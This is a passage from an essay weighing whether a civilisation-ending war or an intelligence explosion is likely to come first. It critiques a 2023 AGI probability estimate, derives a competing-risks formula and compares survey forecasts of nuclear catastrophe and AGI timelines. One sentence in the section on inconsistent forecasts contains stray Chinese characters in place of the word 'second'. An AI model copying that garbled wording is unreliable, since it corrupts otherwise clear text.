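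To test the method further, they applied it to 2100 and got 41 per cent. The method can therefore produce a high number, but this doesn't answer the objection about trade-offs, because they got the higher figure by dropping the training step and raising the other probabilities. Their estimate of the chance of avoiding derailment by war rises from 70 per cent for 2043 to 90 per cent for 2100, even though the longer period leaves much more time for a war. By 2100, only a war that left people permanently unable or unwilling to build AGI would prevent it. This implies that they think most wars that would make AGI miss the 2043 deadline would only delay it.

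### What has changed since 2023

The estimate of running costs now looks the most doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that an AI with the computing needs of a human brain would cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware. Two years later, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for about 7 million digital workers. At $1 million an hour each, they would cost $7 trillion an hour. Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, but it shows that AI can do a lot of skilled mental work with much less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a brain used.

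Both algorithmic steps also look more likely for work done on a computer. AI now completes some programming tasks that take a skilled person many hours, and GPT-6 Astra learned most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical human tester. These results are much weaker evidence that AI could learn to cook, nurse or repair a roof, all of which the 2023 definition includes.

The forecasts for Taiwan have changed less. In May 2023, Metaculus users gave a 5 per cent chance that China would invade by 2025 and an 11 per cent chance that it would blockade the island by then. Neither happened, which is consistent with both forecasts. They gave a 29 per cent chance of an invasion by 2030. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, put a similar question to 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters. The specialists'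 median was 25 per cent and the superforecasters' was 19 per cent. However, the 75 per cent chance that a severe war would cause too long a delay may now be too high, since companies own far more AI chips than they did in 2023 and are building factories outside Taiwan.

To see how much such changes matter, suppose we consider only mental work, which doesn't require robots. Suppose also, using invented figures, that each algorithmic step has a 90 per cent chance, low running costs 60 per cent, and sufficient production of chips and electricity 90 per cent. With the original estimates for regulation, war and the other sources of delay, the result is about 16 per cent, or forty times the published estimate. Removing the risk of war would then add 7 percentage points instead of 0.2, because the technology is more likely to work if war doesn't prevent it.

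### Which comes first?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a deadline, but if we want to know whether war will prevent a singularity altogether, it matters more which comes first. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. Let w be the yearly chance of a war that ends technological civilisation, and a the yearly chance of an intelligence explosion, and suppose that neither ever changes. The chance that war comes in the first year is w. For it to come first in the second year, neither event can have happened in the first, so the chance is (1 − w − a) × w. Adding up all the years gives

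w + (1 − w − a)w + (1 − w − a)²w + … = w/(w + a).

The result is approximate, because it leaves out the small chance that both happen in the same year.

If w is 0.2 per cent and a is 10 per cent, war comes first about 2 per cent of the time. That figure rises to about 9 per cent if a is 2 per cent, and to about 29 per cent if a is 0.5 per cent. The yearly risk of war is the same in all three cases, but civilisation is exposed to it for about 10 years on average in the first, about 45 in the second and more than 140 in the third.

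The formula sets no time limit for one event or the other to happen. Over a limited period, neither may happen. With w at 0.2 per cent and a at 2 per cent, the chances for the period from 2026 to 2100 are about 73 per cent for an intelligence explosion, 7 per cent for a civilisation-ending war and 19 per cent for neither. In the last case, the software would not have arrived by 2100 but might arrive later.

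Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that transformative AGI, if it arrived by 2043, would arrive near the end of the period, after many years in which a war could delay it. They advised anyone who expected it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimate of the chance of derailment. Their 40 per cent chance of severe war over about twenty years is equivalent to roughly 2.5 per cent a year, or 12 per cent over five years.

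Shorter timelines help less if AI progress itself provokes war. Suppose that whenever an intelligence explosion is close, there is a 5 per cent chance that a frightened rival starts a civilisation-ending war. In the example where a is 10 per cent, the total chance of war coming first rises from 2 to about 7 per cent. However fast AI advances, the total can't fall below 5 per cent.

Specialists may not think the technical side of this link is strong. When Williams and colleagues asked how various events would affect the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, the median respondent did not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the median expert's forecast, and fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. The respondents seem to have worried more about wars that escalate than about technology that makes a surprise attack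 possible. On technology, though, the survey asked only about detecting submarines, and a race for decisive AI could also lead to war in other ways.

### Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe

To use the formula, we need a realistic value for w, but the historical record is little help. By the "rule of three", if something has not happened in n years, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its yearly chance is below 3/n. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without ending civilisation, so the upper limit is nearly 4 per cent a year. Civilisation would have about an 85 per cent chance of surviving 80 years at a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, and still about a 20 per cent chance at a yearly risk of 2 per cent. Even the 4 per cent limit may be too low, because nobody would be making this calculation in a world where civilisation had ended.

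Surveys give lower and narrower estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the institute asked 169 people in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to forecast several disasters, debate their forecasts in teams and revise them. Karger and colleagues also asked about engineered pathogens in this tournament. Williams and colleagues asked about a much smaller nuclear catastrophe.

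| Event caused by nuclear weapons | By | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million people die | 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 2050 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Humanity dies out or falls below 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The first row comes from Williams and colleagues and the others from the tournament. In both surveys, the deaths had to occur within a five-year period, except in the question about extinction. Only 13 nuclear experts answered the tournament's questions.

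None of these events is the same as the end of technological civilisation. Ten million deaths would be about 0.1 per cent of humanity, fewer than in either world war. The death of a tenth of humanity might or might not destroy the industries that AI depends on. Extinction would end AI development, but so would many disasters that left far more than 5,000 survivors. The probability that technological civilisation ends is therefore probably between the figures in the last two rows.

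The forecasts are not very consistent. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a 1.8 per cent chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. Those in 2024 gave only a 1 per cent chance of nuclear weapons killing 10 million by 2045. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the第二 figure should be higher, and the five-year difference can't explain why it isn't. The two groups had different members, and the earlier one made its forecasts during the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Individual opinions varied even more, with the middle half of the experts in 2024 giving answers between 1 and 18.5 per cent.

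Much of the disagreement in the tournament was about nuclear winter. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. This may explain why the experts' forecast for the death of a tenth of humanity was twice the superforecasters', but their forecast for extinction was more than seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave higher forecasts paid more attention to false alarms and narrow escapes during the Cold War, though nobody can measure how close those came to causing a war.

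Near-term forecasts can differ just as much. In October 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16 per cent. Six weeks later, another group, Good Judgment, put it at 5 per cent. Russia did not detonate one, which is compatible with both forecasts.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war within a century at about one in a thousand. His definition includes extinction and any collapse from which humanity never recovers. It excludes wars that people eventually recover from, so his estimate doesn't cover a war that would only delay the singularity.

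The experts' median forecast for 2100 implies a yearly chance of about 0.11 per cent that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' median implies about 0.05 per cent. For 10 million deaths by 2045, the experts' median implies about 0.24 per cent a year. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gives a combined figure of about 0.09 per cent from an earlier version of the 2024 results. If these forecasters are right, the 0.2 per cent in the example above is rather high for a nuclear war that ends civilisation.

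### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of AGI vary much more than forecasts of nuclear war, partly because forecasters define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This definition is much easier to meet than the 2023 one in that it doesn't require robots, but its standard for mental work is high.

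The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. They gave a 50 per cent chance by that date assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80 per cent likely, so the overall chance is about 0.8 × 0.5. It reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions.

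The panel may be too cautious. At the start of the survey, the longest software tasks that any AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability took a skilled person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over 3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. But results on programming tasks may be a poor guide to when AI will outperform lawyers, managers and teachers.

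Another question in the survey was more closely related to a singularity. Panellists rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans, the comparison Vinge used in his 1993 forecast. On average, experts gave level 10 an 11 per cent chance, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 per cent. Both groups thought level 8 was the most likely. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average forecast rose by 0.2 levels among experts and by 0.4 among superforecasters.

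Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland expect much faster progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also cut about a year and a half from their median forecasts for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

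They changed their minds mainly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Based on measurements, Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which saves 15 months over ten doublings. He also reduced the length of task that he thought an automated coder would have to complete with 80 per cent reliability from three years of human work to one. This second change was mostly a judgement about how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. If the doubling time stays constant, it removes only about 1.6 doublings, or six months.

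Kokotajlo and Lifland now make these forecasts assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without wars, regulations or voluntary pauses. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered without this assumption, so its 80 per cent should already include the chance that a war prevents AGI. Subtracting the risk of war from the panel's forecast would count it twice, but Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts need to be adjusted somewhat to allow for it.

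### Combining the forecasts

The panel's overall chance of 40 per cent by 2050 is equivalent to about 2 per cent a year. If we take the experts' 0.11 per cent a year for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, and treat AGI as an intelligence explosion, war comes first about 5 per cent of the time. With the superforecasters' figures, it comes first about 2 per cent of the time. On something like Kokotajlo's timeline, with an even chance of success within about three years, the yearly chance is above 20 per cent and war comes first less than 1 per cent of the time. If we instead use the experts' 11 per cent chance of an impact like the rise of humans by 2040, the yearly chance is about 0.8 per cent and war comes first nearly 12 per cent of the time.

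The simplifications in these calculations partly offset one another. Many wars that killed a tenth of humanity would leave AI development possible, so *w* is probably too high. But AGI might take years to lead to an intelligence explosion, or fail to do so, which makes *a* too high in most of the examples. Engineered pandemics are also a danger. Adding the tournament specialists' 3 per cent for an equally deadly one by 2100, whatever its cause, would raise the experts' result from about 5 to 7 per cent.

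A war that delays AI is much more likely than one that prevents it for ever. The specialists surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave a 25 per cent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030. They forecast that an invasion would roughly double the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, from 5 to about 10 per cent, so they apparently thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that an invasion would not be followed by a catastrophe. Ord estimates only a 0.1 per cent chance of permanent failure through nuclear war in a century.

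The panel left a 20 per cent chance that most of its members would not agree by 2100 that AGI existed, and nuclear war is not the main reason. The tournament experts gave an 8 per cent chance of a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity. Even if every such war came before AGI and prevented it for the rest of the century, that would account for less than half of the 20 per cent. Inadequate software could explain much of the remainder, but so could regulation, high costs or continued disagreement within the panel about whether a machine met the definition.
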